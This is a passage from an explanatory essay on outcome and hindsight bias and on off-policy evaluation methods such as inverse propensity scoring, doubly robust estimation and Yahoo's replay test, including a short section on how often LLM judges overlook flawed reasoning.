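The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2019 that hindsight bias is often rational. A juror who learns that a flood happened gains evidence about what the city knew beforehand. Even if she has already read everything the city had, she may have misjudged how strongly it pointed to a flood. Once she learns that there was one, she should think her estimate was more likely too low than too high.

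This argument can justify a change of verdict. Suppose the precaution was worth its cost only if the evidence supported a risk above 10%. A juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the evidence supported a risk of 5% and a 40% chance that it supported a risk of 15%. Her average estimate is 9%, so she would excuse the city. She then learns that there was a flood. Because a flood is three times as likely at a risk of 15% as at 5%, she should raise the probability that the evidence supported 15% from 40% to 67%, which raises her average estimate to 11.7%. She can now conclude, without any error in reasoning, that the city should have acted.

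In general, if a person's estimates of the earlier probability have a mean of m and a variance of v, then learning that the event occurred should change the mean to

m + v / m

If a juror is certain that the evidence supported a probability of 9%, her estimate has zero variance, and learning the outcome shouldn't change it. The more doubt she has, the more she may reasonably revise it.

The formula also gives a rough test of whether a particular shift is reasonable. Fischhoff's readers went from 34% to 57%. For that shift to be reasonable, a reader's estimates would need a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, almost as much as if every figure from 0 to 100% were equally likely. That much doubt may not be absurd for people reading a short account of an unfamiliar war, but it would mean they had very little idea what the account supported. Experienced anaesthesiologists reading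 a case in their own field should be less uncertain, but the test doesn't work for their study, which measured verdicts rather than probabilities.

Hedden's argument therefore weakens the evidence from Fischhoff, the jurors and the anaesthesiologists, but not the evidence from experiments in which participants could plainly see the odds or the effort. If a fair wheel is known to pay 80% of the time, the result of a spin adds no information about the odds. The principals in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment had already observed the effort, so they had no reason to infer it from luck. The case of the basketball coaches is close to these, because the final margin already gives nearly all the information that a win or loss would add.

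Participants might still have doubted what the experimenters told them. Baron and Hershey accepted this possibility, but they would count such doubt as a bias too unless the participants had a good reason for it. On balance, the experiments with known odds are strong evidence that outcomes affect judgement directly. The much larger shifts among professionals probably combine this bias with some legitimate inference, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

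### Hiding the result

The most reliable remedy is to keep the result from the people who judge the decision. Academic journals can do this with a *Registered Report*, for which they review the question and methods and decide whether to publish before anyone has the results. Reviewers who see the results can be swayed by them. In an experiment described by Aiyer and colleagues, Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent reviewers two versions of an invented manuscript that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers recommended the positive version for publication more often.

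A hospital could likewise remove the injury from the file before it asks colleagues whether the care was appropriate. If it reviews only cases that went badly, reviewers will guess the outcome, so it would also have to include cases that went well. Hiding the injury can also remove evidence, because it may be the only sign of something the doctor failed to write down. The hospital could therefore have reviewers record a verdict before they see the outcome, then let them revise it if they explain what they learned from the outcome.

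Someone other than the judge probably has to hide the outcome. When Brownback and Kuhn let principals decide whether to find out about an agent's luck, the principals didn't avoid the information that biased them. When agents controlled the information, they used it to reduce their punishments.

### Writing things down and comparing cases

Decision makers can also keep a dated record of their reasons and probabilities from before the result comes in, because knowing the outcome can distort their memory of what they expected. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Ruth Beyth and Fischhoff asked people how likely various outcomes of the trips were. Afterwards, the participants tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things that happened.

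A record does much less to reduce outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey's students were given the exact probabilities and still rated decisions lower when they failed. How evaluators use the record may matter more. Baron and Hershey recommended re-analysing a failed decision from the decision maker's position at the time. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and colleagues found in 2016 that people showed less outcome bias when the researchers drew attention to the decision makers' intentions before asking for an evaluation.

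Warning people seems to have little effect. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group instructions designed to counteract hindsight, but their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the other jurors. The students who agreed that outcomes were irrelevant had, in effect, already accepted such a warning.

Comparing cases side by side looks more promising. A person who sees the same decision succeed in one case and fail in another can notice that it deserves the same rating in both. In the original heart-surgery cases, where each student judged both versions, the outcome moved the ratings by 0.90 and 0.25 points. In the replication, where nobody saw both, it moved them by 1.36 and 0.86. The two studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The students in the original study also saw the paired cases far apart in a long list, not side by side. Evaluators outside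 the laboratory rarely have a matching case with a different outcome, but they could ask a colleague to write one, as the researchers did for the anaesthesiologists.

### Legal deference

Courts usually can't hide the outcome from the people judging a decision, because people rarely sue over decisions that turned out well. American company law deals with this partly through the *business judgment rule*, under which courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith, and in the honest belief that it would benefit the company. Shareholders who have lost money must overcome that presumption before a court will consider whether the decision was wise.

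Under the rule, courts focus on how the directors decided. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing a proper valuation. The price was well above the shares' trading price, so a judge who looked only at the result might have found little fault with the decision.

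Deference to directors reduces the number of cases in which judges' bias can do harm, but it doesn't make the judges less biased. It does this by protecting careless directors as well as unlucky ones, as long as the careless ones keep a respectable record of their meetings. A judge who knows that a company collapsed may also be quicker to find fault with the meeting that preceded the collapse.

### Asking a chatbot

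Evaluators could also seek advice from something that has no stake in the result. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial in which the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, gave some of its 3,793 participants, all adults in Britain and the United States, access to a chatbot. In the scenario for outcome bias, participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by taxi. According to a very accurate app, 15% of drivers who take the express route arrive late, against 11% on the industrial route. The driver took the industrial route. Half of the participants read that the passenger caught the flight, and half read that a truck delayed the taxi and the passenger missed it. Everyone then chose a route for the next trip.

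One late arrival is a reason to change routes only if the app's figure is based on very little data. One more late trip would raise the 11% above 15% only if the figure came from 21 or fewer earlier trips. A driver with a reliable app should therefore stay with the industrial route.

Without a chatbot, the share of people who chose the express route was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight than after the smooth journey. Among people who had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering, the gap was 10 points. The chatbot did not significantly reduce the gap when consulting it was optional, or when it asked questions that encouraged people to reflect without recommending an answer.

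The result is encouraging but uncertain. Waiting for the chatbot's replies took time, and only 70% of those required to use it finished the survey, compared with 94% of those who had no chatbot. If those who gave up were the most likely to change routes, the true benefit would be smaller. BIT calculated that in the worst case it could shrink substantially or even reverse. Participants may also have copied the chatbot's answer without judging any better themselves. In tests of two other biases in the same trial, people who had used the chatbot showed no lasting improvement once it was removed. The scenario also measured what people would do next, not how they rated the decision they had already made.

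### AI judges and faulty reasoning

Developers increasingly use language models to compare other models' answers. A model used this way could make a similar mistake if it accepted bad reasoning because the final answer was right, which researchers call *fallacy oversight*. For example, it might accept an answer that correctly says 3.8 is greater than 3.11 but gives as the reason that 3.8 has fewer digits.

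Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested for this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), using 500 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Each question had two answers that reached the correct result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. An AI model then rewrote the better answer so that its reasoning no longer made sense. A good judge should then switch to the other answer. The researchers counted how often each judge failed to switch, and corrected for how often it changed its verdict by chance when given the same question twice.

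GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, missed the broken reasoning in 35 of 100 cases beyond chance. For the five language models from 2026, the figure ranged from 2 (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 10 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Only Gemini's was clearly above the 5 in 100 that Lukassen and colleagues had set as the smallest effect worth calling a bias. For eight cheaper models that return a probability for each option without an explanation, the figure ranged from 1 to 12.

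On this test, current AI judges seldom overlook a bad argument because it reaches the right answer. But the test is easier than many real tasks because the judge always sees a sound argument beside the broken one, and this contrast also seems to help people. Lukassen and colleagues did not test judges that score one answer at a time. Both answers are also correct, so the judge can't choose between them by their results. A test closer to Baron and Hershey's would ask the judge to compare careful reasoning that reaches a wrong answer because of one small slip with nonsense that reaches the right answer, and say which was better thought out.

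## How can past outcomes evaluate a policy that was never used?

Companies and hospitals can record thousands of similar decisions and still not know how the alternatives would have turned out. A website's log records which advertisement each visitor saw and whether they clicked, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. A hospital considering a new rule for choosing treatments has results only for the treatments its doctors gave.

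*Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy, the *target policy*, from outcomes recorded while a different policy, the *logging policy*, was making the decisions. This avoids having to test the target policy on real visitors or patients, which takes time and money and can harm them if the policy is bad.

### Why the plain average doesn't work

Suppose a shop's website has two versions of a page, A and B. For each of 100 visitors, it showed A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. A visit counts as a success if the visitor buys something. The shop wants to know how well it would do if it showed A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75.

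| | Times shown | Successes | Success rate | Logging probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 80 | 24 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Page B | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.75 |

The log has 34 successes in 100 visits, an average of 0.34. This equals 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50, the two success rates weighted by the logging policy's proportions, so it estimates the logging policy's value. A log of a million visits would make that estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't estimate the value of the policy that was never used.

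In this small example, the shop could simply weight the same success rates by the target policy's proportions, which gives 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.45. But on a real website, the best page may depend on a visitor's age, location and browsing history. Few visitors share the same combination of these, so the shop can't estimate a separate success rate for every page and every kind of visitor.

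### Reweighting the outcomes

*Inverse propensity scoring* avoids the need for those separate rates. It multiplies each recorded outcome by an *importance weight*, the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging policy's probability of it. (The logging probability is also known as the propensity.) The estimate is then the average of the weighted outcomes:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum, over all n rounds, of (weight × outcome)

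The weight is 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.3125 for page A and 0.75 / 0.2 = 3.75 for page B. The estimate is therefore

(24 × 0.3125 + 10 × 3.75) / 100 = (7.5 + 37.5) / 100 = 0.45

Each success with B counts 3.75 times because the target policy would show B 3.75 times as often.

To see why this works in general, take a single situation x, such as a particular kind of visitor. Write p(a) for the logging policy's probability of action a in that situation, π(a) for the target policy's probability, and q(a) for the action's average outcome. The logging policy chooses a with probability p(a), so the average weighted outcome is

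sum over actions of p(a) × [π(a) / p(a)] × q(a) = sum over actions of π(a) × q(a)

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the target policy's expected value in that situation. If situations appear in the log as often as they would under the target policy, the average over the whole log is an unbiased estimate of that policy's value, meaning that it is right on average. This holds for any values of q(a), so nobody has to predict how visitors will behave.

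Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson proposed this kind of weighting in 1952 for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted it much later. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, studied methods based on it for learning the value of one policy while following another. The weight for a sequence of decisions is the product of the weights for each step, so it can become extremely large or small if the sequence is long.

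### High fares and full planes

Weights can also correct a comparison that gets the direction of an effect wrong. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes an airline whose prices and sales both rise during the holidays. A program that learns from the airline's records might predict that raising prices will increase sales. Suppose that half of all days are holidays and that the chance of selling a seat is as follows.

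| | Sold at the low fare | Sold at the high fare | Chance that the airline charges the high fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Holiday | 90% | 70% | 80% |

The high fare reduces sales by 20 percentage points on both kinds of day. But most of the high-fare seats were for holidays, so the airline sold 62% of them, compared with 58% of the low-fare seats.

If the target policy is to charge the low fare every day, a low-fare seat has a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 on a quiet day and 1 / 0.2 = 5 on a holiday. Seats at the high fare have a weight of zero, since the target policy would never charge it. The estimate then averages

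0.5 × 0.8 × 1.25 × 50% + 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 × 90% = 70%

This is the correct figure for the low fare, halfway between 50% and 90%. The same calculation gives 50% for always charging the high fare.

### The cost of large weights

A few heavily weighted rounds can dominate an estimate. In the shop's log, the 20 visits to page B account for 37.5 of the 45 weighted successes. Statisticians describe the resulting loss of information with the *effective sample size*:

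effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 80 × 0.3125 + 20 × 3.75 = 100, and their squares add up to about 289. The effective sample size is therefore 100² / 289, or about 35. The hundred recorded visits are roughly as informative about the target policy as 35 visits would be if the shop had used that policy.

If the true success rates are 30% and 50%, the average from 100 visits under the target policy would typically differ from its true value by about 0.05 (the standard error). With 35 visits, the standard error would be about 0.085. For plain inverse propensity scoring, it is 0.11, larger than the effective sample size of 35 suggests. The shop therefore has some evidence that the new policy would do better than the old one, but the estimated improvement is also 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance.

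Part of the problem is that the log may contain more or fewer visits to B than expected. Suppose B had come up 26 times, with 13 successes, and A 74 times, with 22 successes. The shop would see B at least this often in about 9% of such logs. The two success rates have hardly changed, but the estimate is now

(22 × 0.3125 + 13 × 3.75) / 100 ≈ 0.56

*Self-normalised* weighting corrects for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds:

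self-normalised estimate = the sum of (weight × outcome) / the sum of the weights

In the original log the weights add up to exactly 100, so the estimate is still 0.45. In the log with extra visits to B they add up to about 120.6, and the estimate is 55.6 / 120.6 ≈ 0.46. The self-normalised estimate is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest outcomes. The plain estimate can fall outside that range, and it would have put B's success rate above 100% if B had produced 27 successes.

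However, the self-normalised estimate is slightly biased in small samples. With a single visit, the weight cancels and the estimate is that visit's outcome, so on average it equals the logging policy's value of 0.34. This bias disappears as the log grows, and after 100 visits the typical error is about 0.085 instead of 0.11.

### Predicting the outcomes instead

The *direct method* uses a model that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation. The analyst then averages the predictions for the actions that the target policy would choose:

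direct estimate = (1/n) × the sum, over all rounds, of [the sum over actions of π(a) × predicted outcome of a]

If a model predicts 0.30 for page A and 0.50 for page B, the direct estimate is 0.45 for every visitor. The calculation doesn't divide by small logging probabilities, so it usually varies much less from one log to another. The model can also use patterns across visitors, for example by predicting a 34-year-old's response from those of 33- and 35-year-olds.

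This again judges the policy by predicted value. Analysts normally fit the model to past outcomes, but the estimate is an average of the model's predictions, and the calculation doesn't directly check whether they came true. A model that predicted 0.34 for both pages would give an estimate of 0.34, no matter how many visitors had bought something after seeing B. Models are also likely to be least accurate for actions that the logging policy rarely chose, which may be the ones the target policy would choose most.

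### Correcting predictions with outcomes

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches. The *doubly robust* estimator begins with the direct estimate and adds a weighted average of the model's errors:

doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + (1/n) × the sum, over all rounds, of weight × (outcome − predicted outcome)

Take the poor model that predicts 0.34 for both pages. It expects 80 × 0.34 = 27.2 successes from A, which is 3.2 more than there were, and 20 × 0.34 = 6.8 from B, which is 3.2 fewer. The correction is therefore

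[0.3125 × (−3.2) + 3.75 × 3.2] / 100 = 0.11

Adding this to the direct estimate of 0.34 gives 0.45. In this way, the realised outcomes have corrected a prediction that was badly wrong.

The doubly robust estimator also works if the model is good but the weights are wrong. Suppose the shop mistakenly believes that it showed each page half the time, so it uses weights of 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Inverse propensity scoring then gives only 0.27. If the model predicts 0.30 for A and 0.50 for B, its errors on each page sum to zero, and multiplying them by the wrong weight doesn't change that sum. The doubly robust estimate therefore stays at 0.45.

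| | Correct logging probabilities (0.8 and 0.2) | Wrong logging probabilities (0.5 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Doubly robust, good model (0.30 and 0.50) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Doubly robust, poor model (0.34 for both) | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The same reasoning holds in general. If the weights are right, the weighted predictions subtracted in the correction average out to the direct estimate, so the model's predictions cancel, leaving the average of the weighted outcomes. If the model is right, its errors average zero for each action in each situation, so the correction averages zero whatever the weights are. Either way, the estimator is *consistent*, meaning it approaches the target policy's true value as the log grows.

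When both the model and the logging probabilities are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. For page B, the poor model's prediction is too low by 0.16. The mistaken logging probability of 0.5 makes the weight 0.4 times what it should be, so the correction removes 40% of the prediction error and leaves 60%. A 10% error in the weights would leave only a tenth of the prediction error. Small errors in both therefore do little harm, though the estimate can still be poor when both errors are large, as in the last cell of the table.

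The doubly robust estimator is also less affected by chance, because the large weights multiply only the model's errors, not the whole outcome. In the shop's case, the typical error falls from 0.11 to about 0.085 with the good model and about 0.088 with the poor one.

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on nine public datasets of items, such as handwritten digits, that had to be sorted into 4 to 26 classes. They trained a program for each dataset and measured its true error rate on items it had not seen. To make the data resemble a log of decisions, they then picked one class at random for each item and revealed only whether it was correct. They repeated this 500 times for each dataset and estimated the program's error rate each time.

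The direct method's estimates were wrong by 6 to 28 percentage points, while inverse propensity scoring and the doubly robust method had an average error of less than one point. The doubly robust estimates varied less than those from inverse propensity scoring on most datasets. On the largest, with 20,000 items, their typical error was 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for inverse propensity scoring. But the direct method did better than inverse propensity scoring on the two smallest datasets, where chance contributed more to the error than bias did. The experiment rather favoured weighting, because the researchers knew the logging probabilities exactly and used a simple linear model for the predictions.

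### What the log must contain

These methods need the logging probabilities, or a good estimate of them. A website can record the probability it used each time it chooses a page. Doctors don't choose treatments with set probabilities, so an analyst has to estimate how likely similar patients were to receive each treatment. The doubly robust estimator allows for some error in that estimate if the outcome model is good.

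The logging policy must also have had some chance of choosing every action that the target policy might choose, a condition called *overlap*. If the shop had always shown page A, the weight for A would be 0.25, and inverse propensity scoring would give 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, as if B never led to a sale. The direct method would still produce a figure for B, but it would be a guess made without any outcomes from B.

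The log must also record everything that affects both the choice of action and the result. Any such factor missing from the log is a *hidden common cause*. If the airline's records did not include the season, an analyst would see only that it charged each fare half the time, and would estimate that the low fare sells 58% of seats instead of 70%. But if the airline set its fares at random and recorded the probability it used for each one, the analyst could calculate the right weights without knowing the season. It is therefore much safer to randomise deliberately and record the probabilities than to reconstruct afterwards why people made their choices.

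Finally, the new policy has to be applied to the same mix of situations as the old one, and each action has to work as well as it did before. The simple formulas also assume that one decision doesn't affect the next, so they would not suit a shop that attracts more customers tomorrow by lowering its price today.

### A test at Yahoo

Real logs rarely meet all of these conditions, so comparing the estimates with live results is useful. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) reports such a comparison for Yahoo's front page, which featured one news story at a time. For ten days in November 2009, the site showed some visitors a story picked at random from a pool of about twenty, which produced a log of about 40 million events.

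The researchers evaluated policies with a method called *replay*:

1. Take the next event in the log and ask which story the target policy would have shown that visitor.
2. If it is the story the visitor actually saw, keep the event and record whether the visitor clicked.
3. If it is a different story, discard the event.
4. At the end, divide the number of clicks by the number of events kept.

When each story shown is chosen uniformly at random from twenty, a match has an importance weight of 20 and a mismatch has a weight of zero. For a policy that doesn't randomise, replay therefore gives the same estimate as self-normalised weighting. Replay is simple, but it keeps only about one event in twenty.

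Over the same ten days, Yahoo showed other visitors whichever story seemed to have the highest click rate, and updated its choice every five minutes. Li and colleagues replayed those choices on the random log and compared the resulting click rates with the live system's. The two were very close, for individual stories and for each day overall. The error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of matching events, as the theory predicts.

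People in the live group often saw the same story several times, and they were probably less likely to click on it after the first. This breaks the assumption that visits are independent, so the researchers counted repeated views of a story by the same person as one.

A second comparison involved three programs that learned from clicks while running. Yahoo sometimes forced a story onto the page for business reasons that did not appear in the log, so the researchers couldn't directly compare offline and live click rates. Instead, they divided each program's offline estimate by its live click rate and checked whether the ratio was similar across programs. When they plotted one program's daily ratios against another's, the slope was 1.019 for two simple programs over 16 days in 2009, and 1.113 for a simple and a personalised program over 18 days in 2010.

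Li and colleagues concluded that replay gives reliable comparisons. That seems fair for large differences, but a slope of 1.113 suggests that offline estimates might favour one program over another by about 10%. In a separate test, two of their better-known algorithms differed by less than that, about 4% in estimated click rate.

*Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) raised a more serious objection to using replay for programs that learn. A news story is active for between a few hours and two days, and its click rate falls during that time. Because replay discards most events, a program has far fewer chances to learn about a story before it disappears than it would on the live site. The paper calls this *time acceleration* and suggests it is probably why a simple program that ignored differences between visitors won a competition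 that used replay on Yahoo data. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison of Yahoo's five-minute choices, because the researchers had fixed those choices in advance.

### Adding simulated data

Recent work applies the same correction to more powerful predictive models. A *generative model* trained on real records can simulate as many cases as the analyst wants under a new policy. But if the model is wrong, simulating more cases makes the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

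*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to calculate a *confidence interval*, a range that should contain the policy's true value in a stated share of cases, such as 95%. One of them, DR-PPI, trains a generative model on half of the real records and uses it to simulate the target policy. It then corrects the result with the other half by taking each real case's weighted outcome and subtracting the average simulated outcome from the same starting point. It repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two results to get the final estimate.

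One test used a simulator of patients with sepsis, in which the target policy's true value was −0.56. Adding simulated cases to the real ones and applying importance weights gave an interval only 0.008 wide that missed the true value. DR-PPI's interval was 1.19 wide and contained it. Importance weighting on the real data alone gave an interval that also contained it but was at least 1.48 wide. Over repeated trials in four settings, DR-PPI's 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time.

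The simulated data did not always help. On records of hospital patients receiving potassium, DR-PPI's interval was also 1.19 wide, around a true value of 0.746, and a version of ordinary importance weighting gave a slightly narrower one. An interval that wide would hardly help a hospital choose between two treatment rules. The method also depends on accurate logging probabilities. In a stock-control simulator with eleven equally likely actions, when Mandyam and colleagues changed the assumed probabilities of ten of them by 0.02 each, the intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time.

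### Smoothing the weights

Zhu (2026), in *From Weighting to Modeling*, tries to reduce the instability of the weights. The method multiplies each outcome by the target policy's probability of the recorded action, then fits a smooth curve that relates these products to the logging probabilities. The analyst then adds up the curve's values for all available actions instead of dividing by small logging probabilities.

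The shop's log has only two logging probabilities, so the curve needs two points. At 0.8, the average product is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and at 0.2 it is 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375. A curve through both points gives 0.075 + 0.375 = 0.45. In the log with extra visits to B, the curve method still gives about 0.45, while inverse propensity scoring gives 0.56.

Zhu reports that in experiments this approach had low bias and lower variance than existing methods. But the proven rate at which its error shrinks is somewhat slower than for ordinary importance weighting, so its advantage may be smaller in very large logs. A second version also uses predicted outcomes but is not designed to be doubly robust.

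### Learning from people's preferences

Developers can use the same ideas to train language models. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. A typical dataset contains prompts, two answers to each, and a record of which answer someone preferred. The model that wrote the answers is the logging policy, usually called the *reference policy* in RLHF. The model in training is the target policy, and nobody has compared the answers it would write.

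Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often people would prefer the new model's answer to one from the reference policy. They start with a preference model's prediction, then add the difference between each recorded preference and the predicted one, weighted by how much more likely the new model is than the reference policy to write that answer. Each comparison counts twice, once for each answer.

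The preference model and the reference policy can both be wrong. Many preference models assume that every answer has a hidden score and that people tend to prefer the one with the higher score, which rules out circular preferences like those in regret theory. The reference policy may be uncertain if several models wrote the answers. As in the simpler case, the estimator needs only one of the two to be right.

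Xu and colleagues tested this with a model trained to write positive film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier instead of human raters, so they could calculate that the new model's reviews should win 68.1% of the time. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with the wrong language model, or both. With enough data, the estimates became accurate if either the preference model or the reference policy was right. When both were wrong, the error stayed large and barely shrank beyond 800 comparisons.

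They also used the estimator to train models. When summarising Reddit posts, their method won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of a standard training method. In conversations, one version of their method did about as well as the standard method and another did better. GPT-4o, another language model, judged these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence about what people would prefer. Even a perfect estimate of people's preferences would measure only how the answers looked to the raters, who had not seen what happened to anyone who relied on those answers.

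## When do off-policy estimates mislead?

Most of the estimates so far concerned single decisions, such as which page to show a visitor. Off-policy evaluation is much less reliable for a sequence of decisions in which each one affects the next, as when doctors adjust a patient's treatment every few hours for days and each change alters the patient's condition. It can also fail for a single decision if the log lacks something the calculation needs, and the failure may not be apparent from the estimate.

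### Weights that multiply

Suppose the logging policy picks between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the target policy never randomises. When the logged action at a step matches the target policy's choice, that step has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The weights multiply, so a record that matches at all 20 steps has a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Only about one record in a million matches at every step, and all the others have a weight of zero.

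Inverse propensity scoring is still unbiased here, meaning that its estimates average to the true value over all possible logs, but the estimate from any one log can be far off. If the target policy would succeed 80% of the time and the log holds a million records, there is a 47% chance that the log contains no matching success, which makes the estimate zero. Any other log gives an estimate of at least 1.05, which is a success rate above 100%.

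*Per-step weighting* multiplies each reward only by the weights of the decisions that came before it. A reward that follows the first decision then has a weight of 2, and one that follows the fifth has a weight of 32, which lets many more records contribute to the estimate. Per-step weighting doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, contrast diabetes, where an analyst might score a patient's blood sugar at every step, with sepsis, where the outcome that matters is survival.

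### Counting visits instead of sequences

Analysts can avoid multiplying probability ratios across steps by comparing how often each policy visits each state, instead of how likely it is to produce each sequence. Liu and colleagues developed an early version of this method in 2018.

Consider a machine whose owner tosses a coin each week to decide whether to service it. A serviced machine is in good condition the following week 90% of the time, and an unserviced one 30% of the time. The machine is therefore in good condition in 60% of the logged weeks, and it would be in good condition in 90% of weeks if the owner always serviced it. Each logged week gets a weight equal to the target policy's share of weeks with that condition and action, divided by the log's share:

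good condition, serviced: 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.5) = 3

worn, serviced: 0.1 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.5

Weeks without a service have a weight of zero. If the machine earns $100 in a good week and $20 in a worn one, the estimate is 0.3 × 3 × $100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 = $92 a week, which is the correct average for a policy of always servicing it. The largest weight stays at 3 however many weeks the log covers.

These ratios are easy to find for a machine with two conditions, but harder for a patient, who may have thousands of possible conditions. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) proposes a method that starts with a guess at the ratios. It uses single steps from the log to work out which states the target policy would reach next, fits new ratios to the result, and repeats. In its exact form, each pass multiplies the error by at most the *discount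 factor*, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With a discount factor of 0.95, a hundred passes would leave less than 0.6% of the original error. Limited data and imperfect fitting add further errors.

Older methods of this kind need a second set of functions rich enough to detect mistakes in the ratios. The new method only needs functions that can approximate the true ratios. But like the older methods, it assumes that the recorded state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Suppose servicing works properly only when the owner does it two weeks in a row. Half the serviced weeks in the log follow a week without a service, so the estimate for always servicing will be too low. Multiplying weights over whole sequences would avoid this mistake, because a matching sequence includes the earlier services.

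The log must also cover the states that the target policy would reach. Where it doesn't, van der Laan and Kallus offer a version that counts rewards only until the target policy first does something the log doesn't cover. If rewards can't be negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's value.

### Actions that nobody tried

Without overlap, inverse propensity scoring gives an estimate that is too low. The shortfall is the target policy's probability of each missing action times that action's average outcome, summed over all the missing actions. For the shop that always showed page A, the shortfall is 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375.

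A learning program can make the opposite mistake. Gottesman and colleagues found that programs trained on sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the programs rated minimal treatment higher, even though the records contained almost no examples of it in patients that sick.

The safest approach is to evaluate only policies that stay close to what people did. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, instead suggest adding data from similar settings. For example, if one hospital has never used a drug but similar hospitals have, their method pools the records, adjusts the weights for differences in patients and prescribing habits, and uses a prediction model to allow for differences between hospitals. On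 data from a real recommendation system, it did better than existing estimators, particularly when the target log was small and many actions were new.

The borrowed estimate is right on average if the model's errors for the drug are the same at the first hospital as at the others. The first hospital can't check this from its own log, because none of its patients took the drug.

### Too many actions

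A large set of actions can make off-policy estimates unreliable even if the log contains all of them. A news site that shows each of 1,000 stories equally often can use only one record in 1,000 to evaluate a policy that picks one story per visitor, and each of those records has a weight of 1,000.

*Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2026) reviews several ways to shrink the weights, all of which add bias. One is to group the actions. If the site sorts its stories into 20 topics of 50 stories each and matches only on topic, the weight falls to 20. But every story in a topic then gets the topic's average score. If visitors click on one story 10% of the time and the topic averages 4%, a policy that always picks that story will score 4% instead of 10%. A model that predicts the differences within each topic can correct this, to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

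Another method, *clipping*, sets a minimum for the logging probability in the calculation. If the minimum is 0.1, an action that succeeds 50% of the time but has a logging probability of 0.01 scores 0.01 × 0.50 / 0.1 = 5%. A common action that succeeds 20% of the time keeps its score of 20%, so it looks four times as good.

Aouali and Sakhi also trained policies on collections of 60,000 to a million items. How easy the training objective was to optimise predicted the quality of the learned policy better than how accurately the objective estimated value. They recommend simpler objectives that don't estimate a policy's value, so anyone who uses them will need a separate way to evaluate the learned policy.

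### Causes missing from the record

A hidden common cause may be the most dangerous failure, because it can reverse a ranking without producing large weights or any other warning. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half are severely ill. Their doctors can see which ones and give those patients a drug much more often, but nobody records the severity.

| | Given the drug | Survived | Not given the drug | Survived |
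|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Severe illness | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| All patients | 900 | 575 (64%) | 1,100 | 910 (83%) |

The drug helps both groups. If everyone got it, 77.5% of patients would survive, compared with 70% if nobody did. An analyst who sees only the bottom row will think every patient had a 45% chance of getting the drug, and will estimate 64% survival if everyone is treated and 83% if nobody is. A larger log would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. The doubly robust estimator wouldn't help, since its prediction model would learn from the same incomplete records.

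If the hospital had recorded severity, weighting would have given the correct 77.5%, just as it gave the right figure for the airline's low fare. Hospitals can therefore avoid this error by recording what doctors look at when they decide, or by randomising the treatment where that is ethical. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset includes every common cause, so analysts have to rely on experts who know the disease.

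Analysts can also accidentally discard a recorded cause when they summarise a patient's history. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a sepsis policy from them. They repeated this four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the sorting program. The new policies agreed with the first on just 26% of treatment choices.

### Conditions that change after logging

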